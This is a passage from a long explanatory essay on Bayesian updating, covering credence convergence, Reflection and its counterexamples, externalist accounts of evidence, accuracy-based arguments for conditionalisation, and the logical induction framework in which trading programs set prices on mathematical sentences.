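and this is what Jeffrey's rule gives. Here rigidity follows from what she expects to learn later. Without the assumption that she will learn only about the bridge, the argument fails, and Skyrms points out that the argument for ordinary conditionalisation then fails too.

### Why credences settle down

If the martingale condition holds from each day to the next forever, the agent must also be certain that their credence in any given proposition will converge to a single value. The proof again uses an imaginary trader, this time one who buys a $1 bet on the proposition from the agent whenever the agent's credence is 0.4 or lower and sells it back as soon as the credence reaches 0.6.

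Each completed round earns the trader at least 20 cents. Whenever the trading stops, the trader holds at most one unsold bet, which can have lost no more than the 40 cents it cost. But the agent considers every trade fair, so the agent must expect the trader's total gain to be zero. Twenty cents times the expected number of rounds therefore cannot exceed 40 cents, so the agent expects at most two rounds, however long the trading goes on. This means the agent must be certain that the swings between these two levels, or any other two, will eventually stop.

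The last steps extend the result from finite stretches of time to an infinite one. The standard theorem does this by assuming countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up just as those of two events do. De Finetti denied that credences must satisfy this axiom. Zabell, in *It All Adds Up* (2002), proved a version of the result from weaker assumptions that allow only finitely many bets at each time. According to Skyrms, this approach is more faithful to de Finetti's philosophy.

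An agent is certain that their credences will converge in this sense, but they can be wrong. Suppose someone is certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. If the coin is in fact fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time they are, the person's credences return to 1/2, and the next toss sends one of them to 2/3 and the other to 1/3. The credences never settle, although the person conditionalises perfectly and satisfies the martingale condition throughout. This is possible because they gave probability zero to the kind of sequence the coin produces. Credences can also converge without converging to the truth, as when a credence stays at 0.5 forever.

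### The roommate

Demski explains radical probabilism using the example of a roommate who is a perfect Bayesian. The roommate conditionalises on every sight and sound, but the person sharing the flat hears only the results. One week the roommate wants a cat. The next week the roommate no longer wants one, and mentions a hairball in a neighbour's flat. Most changes come with no explanation. Demski calls this model Bayes with a side channel because evidence reaches the roommate by a route that the observer cannot see.

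The observer can still check whether the roommate's opinions fit together over time, because the martingale condition and Reflection involve only credences and expectations about credences. If the roommate is 60% sure that the landlord will sell the building but says they expect to be about 50% sure by Friday, the observer can tell that these opinions don't fit together without any evidence about the sale.

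A record of past credences also allows a rougher check. Suppose the roommate starts at 0.5 on many questions that are eventually settled, so that each final credence is 0 or 1. Under the martingale condition, successive changes are uncorrelated, so their squares should add up, on average, to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 per question. A roommate who jumps from 0.5 straight to the answer scores exactly 0.25. One who goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.1 and then to 1 scores 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.61. A single score like that may be bad luck, but if dozens of questions average well above 0.25, the roommate is probably overreacting to something. However, 0.25 is the average expected under the roommate's own probabilities, so a perfect Bayesian with a badly mistaken prior could fail the test too, as the coin-watcher would.

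Diaconis and Zabell studied when one can represent a shift from one set of credences to another as conditionalising on hidden evidence, meaning a proposition outside the agent's own event space. In *Superconditioning* (2024), Simon Huttegger extended this from a single new set of credences to a range of possible ones, and showed that the representation exists exactly when the shift satisfies a generalised form of Reflection.

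Hidden evidence can explain almost any single change in credence, but not every range of possible changes. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that there will be a strike, expects to move to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chances, and satisfies Reflection. We can explain either change by inventing a union official who telephones with probability 0.7 if there will be a strike and 0.3 if there won't. Conditionalising on the call gives 0.7, and conditionalising on silence gives 0.3. But if the agent's present credence were 0.8 and tomorrow's only possibilities were still 0.7 and 0.3, no such official could explain them, because conditionalising on a partition of evidence cannot lower a credence in every cell.

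When the representation exists, the observer cannot tell whether a roommate has secret evidence or has credences that simply move. Jeffrey thought we are in much the same position with our own changes of mind, and saw no need to assume a hidden observation behind every one. *Superconditioning* gives his view some support, since the propositions in the representation are formal idealisations that the agent may never have considered.

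### Drugs, drink and forgetting

Reflection seems to be terrible advice for anyone who expects to think badly. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen considers a person about to feel the effects of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Reflection requires her to be 99% sure today that she can fly, on the supposition that she will be 99% sure of it tomorrow. Van Fraassen quotes Christensen's remark that satisfying the principle in some such cases would be "downright stupid".

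The betting argument still applies to her. A bookmaker can buy from her today, for almost nothing, a bet that pays $1 if she can fly, and sell it back to her tomorrow for 99 cents. Christensen argues that a sure loss from bets made at two different times need not mean that either set of credences is faulty. A bookmaker can also take money from a husband and wife who disagree about the weather, by buying from one and selling to the other, and nobody concludes that married people must have the same credences. The comparison is strong, and to resist it a defender of Reflection has to explain why a person's credences should be tied more closely to her later self's than to her husband's.

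William Talbott's counterexample, also from 1991, involves forgetting rather than irrationality. In van Fraassen's retelling, someone is sure that he had a croissant for breakfast today, but in a year he will have forgotten this morning. If he eats croissants about one day in ten, his credence by then will be about 0.1. It would be absurd for him to lower his credence to 0.1 today to match.

Van Fraassen defends Reflection without amending it. He argues that whatever a hypnotist or a torturer makes a person say does not express that person's opinions, so Reflection does not apply to it, any more than it applies to what she will think when she is dead. For less extreme cases he appeals to integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that belief in materialism comes from a dietary deficiency, and that her own diet will have the deficiency for the next five years. She should resolve to change her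 mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict that she will become a materialist. She should also discount any new sympathy for the view, just as people whose joints ache before rain learn to discount the ache as a sign of rain when their condition gets worse.

This seems right about the scientist, who has been warned and can take precautions, but it is less convincing about drink. Patrick Maher's example is a person who is sure that after ten drinks he will be overconfident about driving home. His later confidence does seem to be his own opinion, and a resolution made while sober may do little to change it. Van Fraassen dismisses the example as an unrealistic cliché, because nobody is certain how drink will affect them. But the drinker violates the martingale condition even if he only expects to be overconfident on average. Van Fraassen's answer to Talbott is weaker still. He suggests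 that in a year the person will have an opinion about how often he ate croissants, but no opinion, or a completely vague one, about this particular day. Someone who knows how often he ate them and has to bet on the day would surely use that frequency.

In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) denies that Reflection is a requirement of rationality and calls the Dutch book argument for it fallacious. He argues, however, that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a shift in belief that violates Reflection. On this account, the woman makes no mistake in foreseeing the drug's effects, but she would make one by choosing to take the drug as a way of forming opinions about flying.

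Forgetting may need its own principle. Spohn (2023) proposes a backward-looking counterpart of Reflection, in which a person defers to past credences instead of future ones. A year later, the croissant-eater thinks there is a one in ten chance that he was sure he had eaten a croissant that morning, and a nine in ten chance that he was sure he hadn't. The average of those past credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1, which should also be his current credence that he ate one.

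### Which changes count as learning?

In 1988, Jeffrey responded by restricting Reflection to changes that the person regards as reasonable. This excludes the drug and the drink, and also forgetting if losing a memory is not a reasonable way to change one's mind. But the restricted principle would be a tautology if a reasonable change were just one that satisfies Reflection, so it needs a separate test of reasonableness.

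Between 2013 and 2017 Huttegger developed one from the value of information. It builds on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Carnap had required people to use all the evidence they have, and Good gave a reason for them to go and look for more. Suppose a person maximises expected utility, can learn for free which cell of a partition E₁, …, Eₙ is true, and will conditionalise on it. Then

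P(E₁) × max U(a|E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × max U(a|Eₙ) ≥ max U(a),

where U(a) is the expected utility of act a, U(a|Eᵢ) is its expected utility given Eᵢ, and each maximum is over the available acts. In words, the person expects to do at least as well by looking first and choosing afterwards as by choosing now, and strictly better if some possible result would make every act that now looks best worse than another.

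Suppose rain has probability 0.4, carrying an umbrella is a nuisance worth $2, and getting soaked would be as bad as losing $10. Going without an umbrella has an expected cost of $4, so a person with no forecast takes the umbrella, at a cost of $2. A free forecast will raise the probability of rain to 0.7 or lower it to 0.1, with equal chances. After a bad forecast the person takes the umbrella, which costs $2. After a good one they leave it at home, at an expected cost of $1. The average cost with the forecast is $1.50 instead of $2, so the forecast is worth 50 cents. The theorem holds because a person who looks first can always ignore what they see and do what they would have done anyway.

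Skyrms showed that the theorem holds without evidence propositions if the agent satisfies Reflection. Conversely, Huttegger counts a change of belief as genuine learning only if the agent expects that, in any decision, choosing after the change would be at least as good as choosing before it. Every such change satisfies Reflection.

For example, suppose an agent's credence in a strike may fall to 0.3, but the agent's current probability for a strike, conditional on that fall, is 0.4. The agent is offered a bet that costs 35 cents and pays $1 if there is a strike, with a refund unless the credence falls to 0.3. The agent now wants the bet, since by its current probabilities the bet will be worth 40 cents if it goes ahead. After falling to 0.3, the agent would turn it down. The agent therefore expects to do better by choosing now than by waiting, so the change does not count as learning. If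 the conditional probability is lower than the future credence instead of higher, the opposite side of a similar bet gives the same result.

The woman who expects the drug to convince her that she can fly fails the test, because she would rather decide whether to step off a balcony now than after taking it. The croissant-eater also fails, because he would rather bet today than in a year on what he ate for breakfast this morning. Neither result relies on Reflection, so the test is not circular in its definition.

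Huttegger's test is still partly circular. Given the extended form of Good's theorem, a change in belief passes the test exactly when it satisfies Reflection. And agents judge whether their later decisions will be better by using their present opinions about how far to trust their later credences. Someone who believes that the drug reveals hidden truths will expect to make better decisions under its influence, so for that person taking it counts as learning. The test does explain why anyone should care about Reflection, since a person who violates Reflection foresees a change of mind that they would not want to guide their choices. But it gives them no independent way of finding out which sources are trustworthy.

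Huttegger's book *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) places this work in Jeffrey's tradition and extends it to learners whose information is much more limited than Bayesians usually assume.

### Changing a conditional belief

The examples so far concern credences in plain propositions. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), Richard Bradley argues that a conditional belief can also change first, without any factual information that explains the change. He then models how other credences should change in response.

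Suppose Maria thinks it 40% likely that her firm will move to another city. She gives her colleague Tom a 50% chance of resigning if it moves and a 10% chance if it stays. On the bus home she thinks about how settled Tom's children are at school, and the 50% becomes 90%. She has learned nothing about the firm's plans, so her credence in the move stays at 0.4. Her credence that Tom will resign goes from

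0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

She has not conditionalised on "if the firm moves, Tom will resign". Doing so would have lowered her credence in the move from 0.4 to 0.25, as conditionalising on "if the light is normal, the cube is red" lowered Sabeen's credence in normal lighting.

Maria might then reason that a firm that would lose Tom is less likely to move. Her new conditional belief would give her grounds to change her credence in the move, and the model that held that credence fixed would no longer apply. Bradley concludes from such failures of rigidity that methods of conditioning are not valid rules of inference but tools in what Jeffrey called the art of judgment, and that the person has to judge when to use them.

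In *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006), Lyle Zynda argues that Jeffrey's view can meet two challenges. The first is that one cannot consistently hold that probabilities are subjective and that some probability judgments are better than others. The second is that a decision theory built on subjective probabilities has no normative force.

The conditions on sequences of belief have some normative force, since Piero ought to rewrite his manual, but they do little to separate good judges from bad ones. Someone who fixes their credences at twenty and never changes them satisfies the martingale condition and Reflection, and their credences have already converged. To explain what this person did wrong, a radical probabilist has to say something about the experiences the person ignored.

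## 2000 to 2023: agents that cannot tell what they have learned

The person who fixes their credences at twenty seems to go wrong by ignoring their evidence, but a critic who says so needs an account of what a person's evidence is. Philosophers since 2000 have given very different accounts, and on some of them people can have evidence without being able to tell what it is. This is a problem for conditionalisation, because such people cannot be sure which proposition to conditionalise on.

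### Evidence as knowledge

Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a person's evidence is whatever they know. Someone who looks at a red wall in ordinary light knows that the wall is red, so their evidence includes that fact and not just how the wall looks. Someone who looks at a white wall under red light has weaker evidence, since nobody can know that a white wall is red. But this second person cannot tell that their evidence is weaker, because for all they know, they know that the wall is red.

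Williamson's best-known example is an unmarked clock. Suppose its hand can point in only five directions, which we number 1 to 5 around the dial, so that 5 is next to 1. Someone glances at it from across a room and cannot distinguish the hand's position from the two next to it. If the hand is at 3, they learn that it is at 2, 3 or 4. If it had been at 2, they would have learned that it was at 1, 2 or 3. Since they cannot rule out that it is at 2, they cannot tell which of these propositions they have learned.

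Jon Williamson (2015), in *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence*, objects that this leaves people unable to work out what their evidence is, even after careful thought. He argues that we cannot require people to fit their credences to their evidence unless they can identify it. Timothy Williamson would reply that no account of evidence can meet this demand. In *Cognitive Homelessness* (1996) he argued that there is no class of facts, not even facts about one's own experience, that a person can always recognise.

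The view has a worse problem if people conditionalise on evidence that they cannot identify. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, develops an example of Bernhard Salow's. Someone wants to believe that they are popular, but their credence is only 1/3. They ask a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if they are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and hide it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend then shows them that cup 1 is empty or that cup 3 is empty, but never lifts cup 2. Conditionalising on either fact raises their credence that they are popular to 1/2. Repeating the procedure can raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, whether or not they are popular.

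The Monty Hall contestant made the same mistake, and could correct it by conditionalising on which door the host had opened. Here the correction is to conditionalise on "I learned that cup 1 is empty", which leaves the credence at 1/3, but only people who can tell what they have learned can do this. Salow concludes that a person's evidence always settles what their evidence is. Gallow concludes instead that people who sometimes cannot tell what they have learned should give up conditionalisation. Few people would be confused about which cup they had seen, and Gallow admits that realistic cases would be more complicated. Still, anyone who accepts Williamson's description of the clock has to explain why nobody could exploit it in the same way.

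### Sensor states without a description

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) treats the question as a problem in robot design. A robot that looks for mushrooms has a camera and a database of credences about its surroundings. A small cube nearby and a large cube further away can produce the same camera signal, so the robot should not become certain of either. Its designers also should not fix the credences that each signal produces, for the reason Carnap gave Jeffrey. They do better to give the robot a probability for each signal in each environment and have it apply Bayes' theorem.

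This seems to require the robot to have beliefs about the electrical activity in its own camera. Schwarz avoids that by adding a set of arbitrary tags to the robot's event space, one for each signal. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching tag and conditionalises on it. A tag, which might be just the letter "A", does not describe the signal or anything else, so no later discovery could show it to be false. Schwarz calls these tags imaginary propositions, by analogy with imaginary numbers.

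When the robot looks at a cloth in a dim room, the tag plays the role that the proposition about how the cloth looked plays in the sensory reply to Jeffrey. The robot conditionalises on the tag, which changes its colour credences by a Jeffrey update and makes no colour certain. Unlike Jeffrey's rule, the model explains where the new credences come from. It also deals with Garber's repeated glances, since the robot can expect a second look to produce the same tag as the first, whatever the cloth's colour.

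Schwarz therefore keeps conditionalisation, but in an event space that includes more than ways the world could be. Jeffrey objected to such schemes on the grounds that people have no prior credences in sensory propositions. Schwarz can reply that the probabilities of tags only encode how the robot would change its beliefs in response to a signal, and are not themselves beliefs. But how the robot updates then depends on those probabilities, so a robot that took the look of a red litmus strip as strong evidence that the strip was blue would still be conditionalising faultlessly. Schwarz agrees that rationality must rule out such a robot, but leaves open what the extra constraint is.

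### The accuracy argument

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defend conditionalisation by appeal to accuracy, the closeness of credences to the truth. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. A credence of 0.8 in rain costs 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. For someone who thinks that a proposition has probability p, the expected penalty of a credence x is

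p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when x = p. Philosophers call a score strictly proper if, judged by any coherent set of credences, that same set has a better expected score than any other.

Their theorem concerns an agent who will learn which cell of a partition is true and chooses in advance what credences to adopt on learning each cell. Under any strictly proper score, the plan to conditionalise on the true cell has greater expected accuracy than any other plan. A plan must give the same new credences throughout a cell E, and the agent's present probabilities within E are proportional to P(·|E). By strict propriety, P(·|E) is therefore the best set of credences to adopt there.

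The theorem assumes that the agent will adopt the credences planned for E exactly when E is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, identifies two conditions behind this assumption, both familiar from Lewis's betting argument. The possible lessons form a partition, and the agent is certain that whatever they learn will be true. Schoenfield thinks either condition can fail for a rational agent. For example, someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but they might also hear only static and not learn it even though it is raining there.

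Schoenfield proves that in general the most accurate response to learning P is to conditionalise on the proposition that P is the strongest thing one has learned. Suppose 10% of rainy days in Singapore bring floods, and the listener would hear about the rain with probability 0.9 on a rainy day with floods and 0.3 on one without. Conditionalising on the rain gives floods a probability of 0.1, while conditionalising on having learned of the rain gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 0.25. Accuracy is therefore also a reason to follow Grünwald and Halpern's advice to condition on "I was told U".

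However, the person looking at the clock learns "2, 3 or 4" only when the hand is at 3, so conditionalising on having learned it makes them certain that the hand is at 3. This certainty would be perfectly accurate, but nobody with ordinary eyesight could reach it. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who derives the rules of updating from accuracy must hold that a rational person who learns P is certain of having learned it. That view keeps a form of conditionalisation but denies what Williamson's clock was meant to show.

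### Planning for one's own mistakes

A person can allow for poor eyesight when planning how to update their credences. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, compare such plans by the credences a person would have after trying to follow them, whether or not the person succeeds. Suppose the person's mind registers the correct position of a clock hand with probability 0.6 and each of the two neighbouring positions with probability 0.2, wherever the hand is. They then adopt the credences they had planned for the registered position, without being able to check it.

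The table shows the expected Brier penalty for four plans, summed over all five positions. The last column assumes worse eyesight, which registers the correct position or one of its two neighbours, each with probability 1/3.

| Credences adopted on registering 3 | Penalty if 60% of readings are correct | Penalty if a third are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in every position | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 in position 3 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
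| 1/3 in each of 2, 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 in 3, and 0.2 in each of 2 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The second row shows the results for someone who tries to follow Schoenfield's rule. They are exactly right three times out of five, but otherwise they are certain of a falsehood and receive a penalty of 2. On average they do no better than someone who never looks at the clock.

With the better eyesight, the last plan is best. The positions were initially equally likely, so when the person registers 3, the hand is at 3 with probability 0.6 and at 2 or 4 with probability 0.2 each. If it is at 3, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24. If it is at 2 or 4, the penalty is 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 1.04. The average penalty is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 1.04 = 0.56, and no other plan can improve on it because the penalty is strictly proper.

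Isaacs and Russell prove the same result for any pattern of errors of this kind. The best credences to adopt on registering t are the probabilities of the true positions given that one registers t. Their own version of the clock has twelve positions and equal chances of the three readings, so this amounts to conditionalising on the three-position interval, as in the table's last column. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, finds this surprising because their general theorem seems to favour a different rule. Conditionalising on the interval is best here because the three readings are equally likely, and it is no longer best once some readings are more likely than others.

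Sometimes the best plan involves no evidence of the usual kind. Suppose that the next person to enter a café is equally likely to be an old friend or a similar-looking stranger. Someone waiting there always recognises the friend, but mistakes the stranger for the friend half the time and cannot tell when this happens. A follower of Williamson might plan to be certain on seeing the friend and to stay at 0.5 on seeing the stranger. In practice, they would also become certain half the time when they saw the stranger. The expected Brier penalty for their credence that it is the friend is then about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5 whatever happens.

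The best plan gives a penalty of about 0.17. If the person seems to recognise the friend, they adopt a credence of 2/3 that it is the friend, because the friend accounts for half of all cases and the stranger mistaken for the friend accounts for a quarter. Otherwise they become certain that it is the stranger. In the first case they become certain of nothing new, so they have not conditionalised on anything about who came in.

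A sceptic may say that the person has conditionalised on "I seem to recognise my friend". This is mathematically correct, and the proof uses it, but Isaacs and Russell argue that the person need not have any credence in that proposition, before or after the update. The registered position, or the apparent recognition, may be only a device for working out how the person's credences will correlate with the world. Greaves and Wallace assume evidence from the start, whereas in Isaacs and Russell's theory the analysis may or may not produce it. A partition serves as evidence only if the person always registers something within the true cell and differences within that cell do not affect what they register.

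Gallow reaches a similar rule by imagining an agent that watches a screen showing a number from 1 to 4. Pressing a button changes the agent's credences. The agent tries to press the button that matches the number, but its hands shake and it sometimes presses the next one instead. Gallow's rule satisfies Reflection, so it blocks the trick with the cups. Oddly, though, if the agent presses the right button 80% of the time, then after pressing button 2 it is only about 66% confident that it pressed button 2.

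Both proposals require the person to know how often they make mistakes. In the table, someone who believes that 60% of their readings are correct expects a penalty of 0.56. If only a third are correct, the same plan gives them a penalty of 0.77, hardly better than not looking. The theory takes these error rates from the person's prior credences and does not explain how to learn what the rates are.

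The most accurate plan can also depend on how accuracy is scored. Isaacs and Russell describe someone so anxious about a brother's application to a music school that they can only sustain credences of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the brother wins a competition, his chance of admission is 90%. On the Brier score, certainty that he will get in then has an expected penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, so it favours 0.5. Schwarz objects that a person whose evidence supports some other credence is irrational in all three states, whereas having an imperfect thermometer is no failure of rationality. The distinction is good but hard to apply to the clock, where the error might come from eyesight or from the judgment that follows.

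Williamson's followers can also respond by denying that future accuracy is the right test. They can say that someone who sees the friend knows who it is and should be certain, even if the same habit would lead them badly wrong with a stranger. In *Accurate Updating*, Schultheis agrees that philosophers who hold such views must give up either conditionalisation or the idea that rational updating maximises expected accuracy, but thinks the usual argument for this dilemma relies on assumptions they reject.

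### Doubting one's own rationality

A person who is unsure what their evidence is will often be unsure what it supports. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, argues that theories based on accuracy have serious difficulty allowing for such doubt. Dorst, in *Evidence*, gives a reason to have it. Suppose two colleagues look at the same two spoons. One is 70% confident that the top spoon is longer, then learns that the other is less confident. If she were certain that their shared evidence supported 70%, she could dismiss the disagreement as her colleague's mistake. But she should take it seriously, so she should already have had some doubt that the evidence supported 70%.

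Doubts about what the evidence supports should also affect her opinion of the spoons. It would be strange for her to be 70% confident that the top spoon is longer and that her evidence supports less confidence than that. Reflection seems to supply the missing connection if we apply it to the credences that the evidence supports now, instead of to future credences. Let R(A) be the credence in A that a person's evidence supports, whatever that may be. The principle then requires

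P(A | R(A) = x) = x.

But this is too strong, as the café shows. Suppose, as Williamson's follower believes, that the evidence supports certainty that it is the friend when the friend comes in, and a credence of 0.5 when the stranger does. A person looking at the stranger should then have credence 0.5 that it is the friend. But if 0.5 is the credence their evidence supports, it must be the stranger, so their credence in the friend conditional on that is 0, rather than the 0.5 that Reflection requires. Dorst proves that, in general, Reflection in this form requires people to be certain that rational credences include certainty about which credences are rational.

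Dorst replaces it with a weaker condition called Trust. In its simplest form, it requires

P(A | R(A) ≥ x) ≥ x.

For example, a person who supposes that the evidence supports at least 70% confidence in A should, on that supposition, be at least 70% confident in A. The café example passes this test. Whoever comes in, the evidence supports a credence of at least 0.5 that it is the friend, so the person's credence stays at 0.5 when they suppose that it does. The evidence supports a credence above 0.5 only if the friend has come in, so on that supposition the credence is 1.

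Dorst shows that Trust is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that people should always prefer to use free evidence. Good had proved that agents who conditionalise on a partition should have this preference, and Trust extends his result to some agents who are unsure what their evidence supports.

This does not extend to Williamson's clock. Suppose the evidence always narrows the hand's location to three positions, the true one and its two neighbours, and supports a credence of 1/3 in each. Let A be "the hand is at 2 or 4". The evidence supports a credence of 2/3 in A only when the hand is at 3, and then A is false. So P(A | R(A) ≥ 2/3) is 0, and Trust fails.

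A bet shows how looking can leave the person worse off. Someone offers them a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the hand is at 2 or 4. Before looking, they have credence 0.4 that it will pay, so they decline. If they look and conditionalise on the interval, they accept only when the hand is at 3, and so lose the 60 cents. Since that happens one time in five, they expect to lose 12 cents by looking. The person in the table with worse eyesight also has credences of 1/3 in three neighbouring positions, but these are centred on the position registered, not the true one. When that person accepts the bet, they win two times out of three.

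## 2016: logical induction, where proofs and trading strategies move beliefs

The people in the last section all received some input from the world, even when they could not tell what it was. Someone who works out a sum in their head may end up with very different credences without any new input.

The definition of π settles whether its 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7, but nobody has calculated that digit. Since about a tenth of the known digits are 7s, a credence of 0.1 seems right. A person who could calculate for long enough would move from 0.1 to 0 or 1. In an early draft of their work on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could make this change just by reasoning in a dark room.

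Standard coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, including the truth about this digit, so it rules out the credence of 0.1. Conditionalising on the result of the calculation would change nothing, because the result would already have credence 1.

Hacking and others proposed relaxing coherence, so that an agent need not respect an entailment between sentences until someone has proved it. This permits a credence of 0.1 in the sentence about π, but also 0.9. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out a standard that favours 0.1. It keeps the idea behind Dutch books but limits the bookmakers' computing power. Without that limit, anyone who had worked out the digit could take money from an agent who had not.

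### Prices, proofs and traders

The theory describes an agent that revises its credences every day. As in the Dutch book arguments, the agent treats its credence in a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

Proofs reach the agent through a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of sentences and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A world is any assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on a given day if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Until the list settles a sentence, some plausible worlds make it true and others make it false.

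The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader issues a rule that fixes how many shares of each sentence it will buy or sell at any given prices. Its running time can grow from day to day, but on day n it must stay below some fixed power of n, which is the usual definition of an efficient program. The rule need not depend on what the sentences mean. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and is guaranteed to receive $1.

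A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every day and every world that was plausible on that day. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is the $4.50 it has paid by day 9, when the shares might still be worthless. On day 10 it is $5 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that.

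An agent meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. This criterion is weaker than immunity from Dutch books, since a logical inductor may lose money to a trader, even a guaranteed amount, as long as the trader cannot win without limit while risking only a limited sum.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computer program and prove that it meets the criterion. The program first gives each trader a budget and scales down the trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than that budget in any plausible world.

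The program then combines the traders into a single firm. It can list every efficient trader because each is a piece of code with a time limit, and it adds the kth trader on day k. The version of that trader with budget b gets a weight of 2^−(k + b), so earlier traders count for more. The weighted budgets add up to $2, which is the most the firm can lose. The firm receives a fixed fraction of each trader's gains, so if any trader's gains were unlimited, the firm's would be too.

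Finally, the program looks for prices at which the firm's orders on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The firm's gains over all time then total less than $1, so the firm does not exploit the agent, and therefore no single trader does.

Such prices always exist. Any list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. If the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade shares of a given sentence, buys them at $1, or sells them for nothing, so it cannot profit. The program tries one list of prices after another until it finds one close enough to an unchanged list.

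Continuity matters because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Its shares are worth $1 if the price is 49 cents, because the sentence is then true, but nothing if the price is 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance its orders. A trader with a continuous rule that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. Over a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Shafer and other statisticians had earlier used a similar method, called defensive forecasting, to choose probabilities that a given continuous betting strategy could not beat.

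### A market with one sentence

Suppose a program takes a very long time to run, and let φ be the sentence "the program prints an even number". On day 1, the only trader relies on the rule of thumb that half of all numbers are even. By day 2, it has had time to examine some shorter programs of the same kind and found that 80% of them print even numbers. On day 3, a proof of φ appears on the list, and the trader's code checks the list.

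| Day | Proof of φ on the list? | Shares the trader buys at price p | Balancing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.5 − p | 0.50 |
| 2 | No | 0.8 − p | 0.80 |
| 3 | Yes | 1, at any price | 1.00 |

A negative number of shares is a sale. If the price on day 2 were 60 cents, the trader would buy 0.2 shares for 12 cents and gain 8 cents if φ is true. At 90 cents it would sell 0.1 shares and gain 9 cents if φ is false. Only a price of 80 cents leaves it nothing to gain. On day 3 it would buy at any price, so the price rises to $1, where buying is no longer profitable.

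Each time, the price moved because the trader's rule changed. On day 2, no new proof about φ had appeared, but the trader had computed for longer. On day 3, the proof affected the price only through the trader. If the trader had ignored the list and kept the rule 0.8 − p, the price would have stayed at 80 cents despite the proof.

A second trader shows how proofs also act through budgets. Suppose the first trader does ignore the proof, and from day 3 a newcomer with equal weight buys 1 − p shares. Their orders cancel when

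(0.8 − p) + (1 − p) = 0,

so the price is 90 cents. Every day the first trader sells the newcomer 0.1 shares for 9 cents. Before the proof, this might have been a good trade, because φ was false in some plausible worlds. Now φ is true in all of them, so the first trader owes 10 cents on those shares and is 1 cent worse off each day. If its budget is $1, it runs out after 100 days. Only the newcomer's rule then remains, and the price goes to $1.

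In the full algorithm, a huge number of traders do this at once. Those that spot a real pattern early keep their money and continue to influence prices, while those that bet against the proofs eventually lose their money.

### A balance point instead of a conditional probability

To move the price of φ from 0.50 to 0.80, the algorithm takes the traders' current rules, their budgets and the past prices, and solves for the prices at which the orders balance. Conditionalising would require a proposition E and the agent's old probability for φ given E, and the algorithm uses neither. We can describe the change afterwards as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4:1, but the algorithm didn't use that ratio to find the new price.

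Even a published proof doesn't have the immediate effect that evidence has in conditionalisation. In the market with two traders, φ was on the list for 100 days while its price stood at 90 cents. The criterion requires the price of a proved sentence to approach $1 eventually, but not by any particular date.

Logical inductors have conditional probabilities, calculated from their prices by the ratio formula and capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning all of an inductor's prices on a sentence ψ produces a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added. Conditioning is therefore one legitimate way to account for a new assumption. The theorem does not imply that conditioning gives the same prices each day as adding ψ to the list and letting the traders respond.

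This is close to what Jeffrey wanted, because beliefs may change without an observation and rigidity need not hold. But the theory keeps something of C. I. Lewis's certainties, because the deductive process never withdraws a sentence. If it published a false one, the inductor would come to believe it, and the traders who doubted it would lose their budgets. The framework can also handle ordinary observations if the published sentences include, for example, a webcam's readings. The designer would then have to decide, as with the security camera, whether to publish "there is a person at the door" or only the pixel values.

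### Convergence and learning ahead of proof

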